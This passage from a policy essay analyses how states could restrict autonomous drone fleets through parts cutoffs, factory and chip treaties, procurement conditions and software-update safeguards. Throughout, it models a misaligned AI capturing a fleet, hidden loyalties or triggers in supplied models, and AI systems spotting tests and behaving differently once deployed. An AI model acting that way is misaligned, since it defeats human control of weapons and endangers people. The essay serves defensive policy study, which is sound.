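| Complete cutoff, six months of parts | 117,000 | 81,000 | 50,000 |
| Complete cutoff, twelve months of parts | 117,000 | 104,000 | 64,000 |
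| Cutoff, but 40% of parts replaceable | 117,000 | 121,000 | 113,000 |
| State makes all its parts, steady output | 117,000 | 158,000 | 193,000 |
| State makes all its parts, output doubles yearly | 122,000 | 275,000 | 1,020,000 |

A partial cutoff hardly works. In the third row, factories still make 2,000 drones a month, exactly as many as a fleet of 100,000 loses, so the fleet never falls below its original size. A leaky embargo would have the same result.

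The timing of a cutoff matters more than its severity. If the cutoff came when the state had a factory and six months of parts but no drones, the fleet would never exceed about 28,500. For a larger fleet, an extra six months of stored parts would delay the fall to 50,000 drones by a year. The decision to cut supplies would therefore have to come early, while the fleet is small and its owner still looks trustworthy.

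If a war used up drones as fast as the war in Ukraine, the fleet would last only about a week. After that, whoever controlled the supply of parts would control how long the fighting could continue. Restricting parts would therefore help against a long war, but not against a takeover that needs only a few days.

### Controls that could bind the builder

A government that makes its own parts can be restricted only by a law it would find hard to waive or by an agreement with its rivals. Either could limit factories, the machines inside them and AI chips, with inspectors to check all three. A treaty on how armies may use autonomous weapons would not limit production.

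**Caps on automated factories.** Treaty proposals about AI have concentrated on chips, and no well-known draft would cap factories. At 2% monthly losses, a fleet eventually levels off at 50 times its monthly production. A cap of 1,000 drones a month would therefore shrink the example fleet toward 50,000, though about 69,000 would remain after four years. By the same multiple, a hidden workshop making 500 drones a month would eventually add 25,000.

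Inspectors would have to verify how many plants exist, how much each one makes and, if the cap concerns automation, how much of the work people still do. Such a treaty would be hard to apply to small drones. Ukraine has hundreds of manufacturers, some of whom cut frames in ordinary workshops. The treaty would work better for large automated plants that build robots and other machines, because there are fewer of them, they use a lot of electricity, and satellites can see them during the months they take to build. Capping those plants would slow the growth that produces the million drones in the last row of the table, but it would not stop a state from building drones with human labor.

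**Registries of machine tools.** Every precision part in a robot comes from a lathe, mill or grinder. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that does not include China, already require licenses to export the most precise milling machines. These rules don't cover machines that stay in the country. A registry would need to record each machine's owner, location and use, and inspectors would have to check that the machine was still there. Some manufacturers already fit sensors that lock a machine when someone moves it.

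A registry that relied on sales records would miss the machines that matter, because factories that reproduce themselves make their own machine tools and never sell them. Inspectors would have to count new machines inside the plants, so the registry's accuracy would depend on how much access they had.

The strongest precedent for inspecting drone factories is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched medium-range missiles. For 13 years American inspectors worked at the gates of a missile plant in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah, checking any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Checking at the gates was possible because missiles are big, but a month's output of small drones fits in a few trucks. Inspectors would need to go inside and compare the motors, magnets and chips coming in with the drones going out.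 Even that would miss a plant supplied from hidden stocks of parts.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another member's territory, but no member did so in the 25 years after it took effect in 1997, partly because a demand amounts to an accusation. A drone treaty would need routine inspections that don't imply an accusation. The inspectors would have to be people with their own instruments and paper records, since an AI that ran the factory would also write its production figures.

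A national legislature could do some of this without a treaty. It could require monthly counts of drones and stored parts as a condition of funding, and send its own staff to check the counts. This would protect against an AI that has captured the factory or the ministry, but not against a government that wants the drones and controls the legislature.

**Limits on AI chips** are the most developed proposal. Buterin's weekly permissions would let international bodies pause industrial AI hardware, with no exemption for armies. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep records that would let inspectors tell whether someone had trained a forbidden model. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025. It would move all but very small groups of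 AI chips into declared facilities under international monitoring.

Inspectors would have to verify how many chips each country holds, where they are and what they compute. Counting the chips is feasible because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones, and only a few firms use those machines. Unlike most chokepoints, this one lies outside the two countries most likely to build a huge fleet. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could in principle refuse to supply either, although at least three of them depend on American protection.

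Checking what the chips compute is harder, and states would resist it most at military data centers. The limits would also apply to the large computers that train an AI or run factories with it, but the small chips that guide drones are too common to count. An AI that already advised a general staff could keep running on its existing computers, so a chip limit would have to take effect before such an AI was in service.

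## Setting conditions when a state buys autonomous weapons

A state that has the chips, the parts and the factory still has to buy the drones. Officials sign a contract, inspectors accept each delivery, and a finance office releases the money. The purchase is the last stage at which a misaligned AI that designed the drones or runs the factory needs human signatures to arm the state. Once the drones are in the depots, the AI needs only a way into their software or influence over the people who command them. Buyers also have the most bargaining power before they pay. They can insist on seeing training data, for example, which a supplier has less reason to hand over afterward.

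Conditions that apply only to new drones take a long time to cover a whole fleet. In the example fleet, a condition added to the contract today would cover about 41% of the drones after one year and 61% after two. The government would do better to set its conditions with the first order, before it owns any drones they don't cover.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It doesn't ban these weapons. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a rewrite by September 3, so a newer version may already have replaced it.

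The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Many people wrongly assume that a person must approve every attack. A commander who has studied the area and decided to send the weapon may then let it choose its own targets. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so the people who review each weapon decide how much judgment is enough. The requirement also relies on the commander's decision to send the weapon, which is the decision an AI adviser is best placed to influence, because the commander may ask it where the enemy is and whether the area is clear of civilians.

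Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. At that stage, the officials must verify that realistic tests accounted for enemy countermeasures, that the weapon resists tampering, and that trained operators can switch its functions off. They also need a completed legal review. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing.

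Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review. The largest group is semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. This group probably includes most of today's attack drones, even those that guide themselves over the last stretch of flight. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or other drones against incoming objects are also exempt, which would cover a Phalanx gun firing at missiles. The directive does not apply to unarmed drones or to systems that aren't weapons, so software that finds targets and recommends strikes could shape a whole campaign without a review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system in its own right.

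A software update can turn a drone that was exempt from senior review into an autonomous weapon. The directive requires a senior review in that case, and a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, targets or missions change substantially. But the armed service that owns the weapon has to submit it for review. If a service asks, a group of Pentagon staff can advise on whether a change needs approval.

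In "cases of urgent military need", any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause has no expiry date and gives nobody outside the Pentagon a role in the decision. A weapon that skips the review must still meet the general requirement of human judgment, but fewer people check that it does.

The Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive and report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The public learns much less than Congress does, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it has applied the directive.

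The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the rewrite and requires a review every year. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to deployment, but also requires systems that people can monitor and correct. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried rewrite risked friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary could trigger such an incident by manipulating weapons that the Pentagon had fielded too fast. That concern applies equally to an AI that already has access to the weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favors a narrow update, because people already use the existing categories interchangeably.

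Targeting doctrine has been moving in the same direction as the memorandum. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a revision that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The revision describes a future shift from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI starts it and a person monitors. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two accounts can both be true, since the official was describing current practice.

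The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, instead requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean a person supervising in real time or setting the weapon's limits in advance. In practice this is closer to the American rule than it looks, because setting limits in advance is roughly what the Americans call judgment. The ministry has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The American directive contains no such promise, though what the British one rules out depends on how much autonomy counts as "full".

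### Terms a buyer could add

A government can ask for more in a contract than its own policy requires. The table compares the 2023 directive with stricter terms. The last two columns are my suggestions and inferences.

| Condition | 2023 directive | Stricter contract term | What would still get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human assent | Judgment about deployment, not about each attack | The warhead arms only after a person approves that target | False information that persuades the person |
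| Lost link | Break off or ask if the weapon can't keep to its limits | Land or disarm whenever the link is lost | An AI that controls the link |
| Acceptance tests | Realistic tests before fielding and after changes | An independent office tests drones it picks at random | A hidden trigger that the tests don't include |
| Audit | "Relevant personnel" can audit the technology | Outside auditors see the training data and the model itself | Harmful data that looks innocent |
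| Several suppliers | No requirement | Different developers, with no shared base model | Flaws that the models have in common |

Human approval is most reliable as a safeguard when hardware enforces it. If approval is only a button on a screen, an AI with access to the control station can press it. Since the 1960s, American nuclear weapons have had locks that open only with a code from outside the weapon. A drone's warhead could have a simpler version, with a different unit holding the key. The lock would add cost and delay to a drone that the Pentagon hopes to buy for $3,000.

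A drone that lands when it loses its link is safer in peacetime but much easier to defeat in war, because the enemy only has to jam it. A buyer could require two settings, with a part that a technician must change by hand to select the wartime one. Switching 100,000 drones this way would take long enough for other people to notice. The landing rule would protect against a fleet captured by an AI only after humans had cut the link, since the AI would have no reason to cut it.

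Random testing can catch tampering with individual drones. If someone altered 1% of a monthly delivery of 5,000, testing 300 drones would find at least one altered drone about 95% of the time. Random testing works much less well for software, because every drone runs the same code. If a flaw appears only when the drone receives a particular signal, an inspector would learn little more from testing 300 drones than from testing one.

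That makes the auditors' access more important. Lamerton and Roger found that checking a model's training data worked better than questioning the model, and the Pentagon has begun to require some of the records needed for such a check. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules in effect since September 8, 2026. Programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve AI-written changes to functions that affect safety or security. Each project must record which models, versions and significant datasets it used, and suppliers of AI services must let designated officials audit their use. These officials work for the buyer, so a legislature that wanted a separate audit would have to ask for its own access.

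Davidson and colleagues recommend that several AI developers supply the military, so that one hidden loyalty or flaw does not reach every weapon. The June memorandum also orders agencies to bring in models from multiple vendors, but its aim is to avoid depending on a single company. Two vendors are enough for that, even if both build on the same open model, but protection against a hidden loyalty requires models with separate developers and separate training data, so a buyer has to ask about both. How much this reduces the risk to the example fleet depends on what else the drones share, and the benefit would shrink if the different AIs cooperated.

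### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, tried to set conditions on the Pentagon as a buyer. The Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. In January 2026 it adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

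Relations worsened after reports that the military had used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked how the Pentagon was using the model, and officials began to worry that the company might restrict it. Anthropic was willing to adapt its usage rules but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any such model in an autonomous weapon, so the argument was mostly about future use.

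On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a product from defense work, and allowed up to six months to replace its technology. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. A district court in California temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26, but the federal appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend the measure challenged there.

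The final rulings also differed. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, held that the designation in her case was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The law in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert government systems, and Lin found no basis to believe Anthropic would do so. On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law is broader and covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that supports neither claim of sabotage.

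Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's noble intentions but considered them legally irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, denying that the law covers "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

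The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and prohibit contractors from using it in defense work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lin's ruling remained in effect, and Anthropic was considering further appeals.

The government's strongest argument is that it should decide, not the supplier, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace a company's chief executive. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they use it. According to PJ Media's account of the court record, Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and intercepted messages that described violence. A supplier that can change what a weapon will do is also a takeover risk, since its chief executive could use that power to install a secret loyalty. To address that risk, the June memorandum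 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

Anthropic has a good argument about reliability, since it has seen more of its model's failures than the Pentagon has. It also stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon could buy from three other companies. "Lawful" is a weak limit in this field because Congress has not legislated on the reliability of the military's AI models, and the directive that governs autonomous weapons can change without a vote. A supplier's refusal is one of the few checks from outside the chain of command.

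I think the key distinction is between a limit the supplier openly states before the contract is signed and a power to change the product afterward. A stated limit lets the buyer refuse or negotiate, and it lets legislators see the dispute. A power to alter or stop weapons already in service could help save a country from a captured fleet, but it could also help someone capture the fleet. If a state wants such a power, the supplier should not hold it alone.

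Even an open limit would be a weak safeguard by itself, because a government that wants autonomous weapons can turn to a more willing company. The memorandum now tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions lasting a year at most. Congress could strengthen the limit by writing it into law. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to Arms Control Today, but such rules can't bind the Pentagon unless both houses pass them.

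### The treaty talks

A treaty would bind governments as well as their suppliers. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other arms. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block any decision.

The latest review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the International Committee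 of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

The UN General Assembly has moved faster, but its resolutions on the subject are not binding. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Fewer states have committed to a binding one. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 at the midpoint of the Geneva conference, though not every UN member belongs to the convention.

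Supporters of regulation argue that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where. That makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, and hard to obey the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. The UN human rights office adds that criminals and armed groups could obtain these weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the campaign demands a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and restrictions on the rest.

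The United States and Russia, which both voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution, are the most important opponents. Opposing governments argue that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, and some add that better sensors and software could make attacks more precise and spare civilians. They also doubt that rivals would keep their promises. According to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026), some American military leaders have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In 2018 China proposed a definition of such weapons that required, among other traits, that they have no means of termination, so a drone with a working off switch would not count.

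The rivals have a technical reason to distrust each other, because the same drone can wait for a pilot's approval or attack by itself, depending on its software, and satellite images cannot show which it will do. Inspectors would have to examine the code and then make sure nobody changed it. A treaty might still help against a takeover by giving officers and legislators a legal reason to refuse a contract, even if its members could not prove others were complying. It would do little about an AI that commands remotely piloted drones, because those are not autonomous weapons under most definitions. The experts' two years also run until late 2028, and by then the armies in *AI 2027* have already taken people out of the loop.

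### How conditions erode

Governments rarely need to abolish a purchase condition to get around it, because urgency gives them reasons to make exceptions. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, he argued for speed on the grounds that war is changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He has a point, since a year-long review may approve a drone that the enemy has already learned to jam.

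A memo Hegseth signed on September 28 aims to speed up the use of counter-drone weapons. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Anyone who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to a central task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also sensibly bans repeating a safety review when nothing has changed. But requiring a signed explanation makes refusal more work for an official who has doubts. The memo covers only defenses against drones, where delay can cost lives on the base that is waiting. In a war, commanders would make the same argument for attack drones.

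The Pentagon also plans to move buying decisions closer to combat units. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a process in which competitions, exercises and combat performance determine which systems the military buys in quantity. More people could then refuse a purchase, but each would see only a small part of the fleet. A unit choosing the drone that fights best would have little reason to notice if every candidate used the same guidance model.

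Human approval can also become a formality if officers have too little time to examine each target. Suppose the example fleet launches its 2,000 ready drones within an hour, each at a different target. One officer would have 1.8 seconds to approve each attack, and spending a minute on each target would take 34 officers. In 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli army disputed the report and said its analysts examined targets independently. A contract could require control stations to limit each officer to 30 approvals an hour. Approving 2,000 attacks in an hour would then take 67 officers. Commanders who were short of officers would want to lift the limit, so only someone outside their unit should be able to do so.

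Tests lose their value when the tested system can recognize them, and this doesn't take advanced AI. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, and turned on the full pollution controls only during the tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments on board.

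A capable AI can recognize a test without such a programmed list of signs. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Later models are probably better at this. An AI being considered for a role in a military headquarters could therefore behave well through every acceptance test and then behave differently once it received real orders.

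The Volkswagen case suggests testing weapons under conditions that match real use. Inspectors could take drones from depots and fly them, with live warheads and ordinary orders, on a range that the software can't distinguish from a battlefield. They could repeat these tests for as long as the fleet is in service. An AI adviser is harder to test this way because it reads the news and the message traffic, and inspectors would have to fake both.

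## Checking whether one software update or shared link could fail a whole fleet

A drone that passes an inspector's test flight today may run different software next week. Suppliers update the software in machines they have already delivered, often over a network, to fix faults or cope with new jamming. An error in one update can cause a correlated failure, in which many machines fail together because they share software, a network link or a supplier. Someone who controlled the updates could also take command of the machines.

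### How an update reaches a drone

A programmer or an AI writes the new code. The supplier signs it with a private key, a secret number used to produce a signature that fits only that file. A server distributes the signed file, and each drone checks the signature with the matching public key it carries. If the signature is valid, the drone installs the file, either automatically or after a crew member agrees. An update is "over the air" when nobody has to touch the machine.

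A valid signature on a software update proves that the file came from whoever holds the private key and that nobody has changed it since, but the code may still be harmful. Hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence broke into the software company SolarWinds in 2019, and the next year they inserted their own code into a product before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update. The hidden code stayed inactive for up to two weeks before it contacted the hackers, and nobody noticed it for months.

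The example fleet has one software supplier, so one person or program could reach all 100,000 drones by controlling the code, the computer that assembles it or the signing key. Controlling only the update server would be less useful if the drones check signatures, because an intruder there could only withhold updates. An AI that writes the code would not need to steal the key, since the supplier would routinely sign and distribute its work.

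A group of Russian volunteers runs one of the few war-drone update chains that outsiders can describe. They write "1001", modified software for DJI's camera drones that removes the manufacturer's flight limits. According to Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, laptops at more than 400 service centers download the software from the group's server, and each drone has to be brought to a center. The group does not publish the software. It claimed to have converted 250,000 drones by the end of May 2025, but outsiders cannot verify that figure.

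In July 2025, intruders broke into the server, displayed false messages on the laptops and shut the system down. The volunteers checked the software installed during the previous week and found no changes, but they told the centers to disconnect the laptops as a precaution. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* notes that nobody claimed responsibility. Shakirov estimates that each day of the pause left 500 to 560 drones unconverted.

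If the intruders had replaced the software without anyone noticing, it would have spread no faster than people could connect drones to laptops. At 560 drones a day, updating the example fleet would take about six months. The service centers could probably work faster in an emergency, but even at 8,000 a day, people would have almost two weeks to notice, much longer than with an over-the-air update.

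Attackers can also do damage without changing the software. Kyiv Post reports a claim by Ukraine's military intelligence that it disabled servers that modified Russian drones depended on, and so cut crews off from the drones. The claim comes from one side in a war, but a drone that needs a distant server before it will work is vulnerable to an attack on that server.

### Accidents that stopped many machines at once

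The most fully explained bad update hit ordinary computers. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software that watches for attacks, and regularly sends it small files describing new attack methods. On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

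CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced about five months earlier. The new type of file had 21 fields, but the program that read it supplied only 20 values. Every test and every earlier file had accepted any value in the last field, so the program had never needed to read a 21st value. When the July 19 file became the first to require a specific value there, the program tried to read one that did not exist, and Windows crashed. A checking tool had passed the file because it was written as if the program would supply 21 values.

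CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. An average of about 109,000 machines crashed for each minute the file was available. At that pace, the file would have reached the whole example fleet in about a minute, provided that every drone was switched on and connected. Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. After ten days, about 99% of the usual number of machines were back online.

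CrowdStrike classified the file as configuration data. Microsoft's certification program had tested each release of the main program, but the data files kept changing afterward. A drone has similar files, such as maps, lists of radio frequencies and descriptions of targets. If a rule required review only when the code changed, all of these files could be changed without review.

Shared links fail in much the same way. On July 24, 2025, Starlink's satellite network went down worldwide for about two and a half hours. Its owner, SpaceX, blamed a software update that overloaded computers on the ground, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The cause of the global Starlink outage was technical work*. Newswav's *Ukraine says Starlink's huge global outage hit military communications* quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who wrote that Starlink was down "across the entire front".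 His crews flew missions without video and used attack drones to scout. Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* quotes a call for local links that don't depend on the internet.

In August another global Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off California for almost an hour, according to *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026). In April the network had struggled when the Navy ran several boats and flying drones together, though in its safety report the Navy also blamed equipment from two other companies. Starlink serves boats from at least two builders, BlackSea and Saronic, so buying from both protects the Navy against a fault in one builder's hulls or engines but not against a Starlink failure.

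Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Jeans that the benefits of a cheap network available everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. That judgment is reasonable for accidents that last an hour, but less convincing if someone can choose when the outage happens, as Elon Musk reportedly did when he ordered Starlink coverage cut in parts of Ukraine in 2022.

A fleet can also stop while its link is working. In May 2025, 30 Navy drone boats that relied on software from the American company Anduril rejected their inputs and idled. Crews worked overnight, towing boats until nine the next morning, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Two months later a boat stalled in another test, and while officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit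 it and vaulted over its deck, according to Reuters. Stopping is therefore safe only if nearby machines can detect it.

At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer's count of at least 100 cars, roughly a tenth of the more than 1,000 the service had in the city. Nobody was injured. The doors opened, but heavy traffic made some passengers afraid to get out, and some stayed inside for nearly two hours. One passenger said that the car's emergency line repeatedly cut him off and that he needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according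 to press reports relayed by ifeng, a Chinese news site.

The cause is still unclear. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that an automated message in the cars gave a "network issue" as the cause, and that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also suspected a communication breakdown. Five months later, Baidu had restarted the service in some outer districts but had not published an explanation, according to the finance site FintecDaily. By then China had also ended a months-long suspension of robotaxi permits (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*).

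The cars may have stopped because their safety rules required it. Driverless cars commonly stop when a self-check finds a problem they can't resolve. This can protect the passengers of a single car, but identical cars follow the same rules, and 100 cars stopping together can close a city's roads. Fortune (2026) considers a San Francisco power cut in December 2025 the closest parallel. Traffic lights went dark, and cars from Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 robotaxis blocked roads and obstructed emergency vehicles.

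### Flaws that would let an intruder take control

In all these accidents the machines stopped, lost contact or hit something, but none came under hostile command. The best public evidence that an intruder could take control of many robots comes from flaws in Unitree's humanoids and four-legged robots.

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless setup of several Unitree robot models. The flaw gave a nearby attacker complete control, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The robots relied on the same built-in secret, so anyone who learned it could use it on all of them. The researchers warned that an infected robot could find others within wireless range and infect them without human help. An attack that spreads this way bypasses the update server and its signatures.

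Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the affected models at the time, and Makris says they ignored his attempts to warn them.

In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two more flaws, in a version of the G1 humanoid. One attack used Unitree's cloud service, which gave any account holder a robot's key without checking who owned the robot. Unitree closed that gap in July but had not publicly confirmed which software version fixes the robots themselves, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Laflamme used only two robots in one room to test whether the attack could spread. Nobody has publicly shown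 a takeover of thousands of machines.

A military supplier would probably protect its drones better than Unitree protected its robots. But armed forces don't disclose such flaws, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that they are rare. Military suppliers also have a similar incentive to use a single secret or server for every machine, because it is cheaper than running thousands of separate ones.

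Failures that only stop machines still matter for a takeover. An AI that had captured a tenth of the example fleet would gain most by disabling the rest, and one harmful update could do that.

### How much several suppliers would help

Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier has a 1% chance each year of sending out an update that disables every drone it serves. If the example fleet relies on that supplier alone, it has a 1% chance of losing every drone in a given year and an almost 10% chance over ten years.

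If the state divides the fleet among four suppliers that have nothing in common, all four have to fail in the same year before it loses everything:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001

That is once in 100 million years, which is hard to believe of any real organization. Engineers who assess nuclear plants allow for common causes, meaning events that disable several backups at once. If a tenth of ruinous updates hit all four suppliers together, the yearly chance of losing everything is

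0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)⁴ ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. A total loss is then 100,000 times more likely than the first calculation suggests.

| Number of suppliers | Yearly chance of total loss, if fully independent | If a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.10% |

A second supplier brings nearly all of the benefit, and a third and fourth add almost nothing. After that, a state would do better to look for what the suppliers share. They may well share a satellite network, a navigation signal, a chip, an AI model that writes their code, or a free autopilot program such as ArduPilot or PX4, which many drone makers use. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would cut the yearly chance to 0.01%.

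More suppliers also mean more partial failures. With four suppliers, the chance that at least one causes its quarter of the fleet to fail is almost 4% each year. A state can usually survive the loss of 25,000 drones, so the extra partial failures are worth accepting if the failed drones only stop working.

Splitting the fleet among four suppliers is less attractive if the failure is an AI taking control of drones. The AI would have four suppliers to try, and compromising any one would give it 25,000 drones, 500 of them loaded and ready. Humans would still command the other 1,500 ready drones, but only if the AI had no way to stop them too. An attacker can also choose when to act and target all four suppliers at once, so probabilities based on accidents would understate the danger.

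### What each safeguard does against errors and hidden triggers

An error usually appears once enough machines run the new software, but a flaw that needs a trigger, such as a date or a radio signal, can stay hidden through any amount of normal use. The CrowdStrike fault was an accidental example that had no effect until a particular file arrived. The ratings in the table are inferred from how each safeguard works.

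| Safeguard | Against an error | Against a flaw that waits for a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Strong, if normal use reveals the error | None, if the trigger comes after the last stage |
| Several signing keys | Weak, unless the signers run their own tests | Moderate, if each signer checks the code separately |
| Rollback | Strong for parked drones, too late for those in the air | Weak; the older version may have the same flaw |
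| Separate code bases | Strong against losing the whole fleet | Moderate, unless one AI wrote them all |
| Manual fallback | Moderate; it keeps part of the fleet usable | Strong only if it bypasses the suspect software |

**Staged rollout** sends an update to a few machines first and to the rest in steps. CrowdStrike adopted it for these files after the crash, pausing at each step to collect data, and gave its customers more control over when and where they receive updates. If the state sends an update to 100 drones and flies each of them ten times, an error that occurs once in 200 flights has about a 99% chance of appearing during those 1,000 flights. For an error that occurs once in 10,000 flights, the chance is below 10%.

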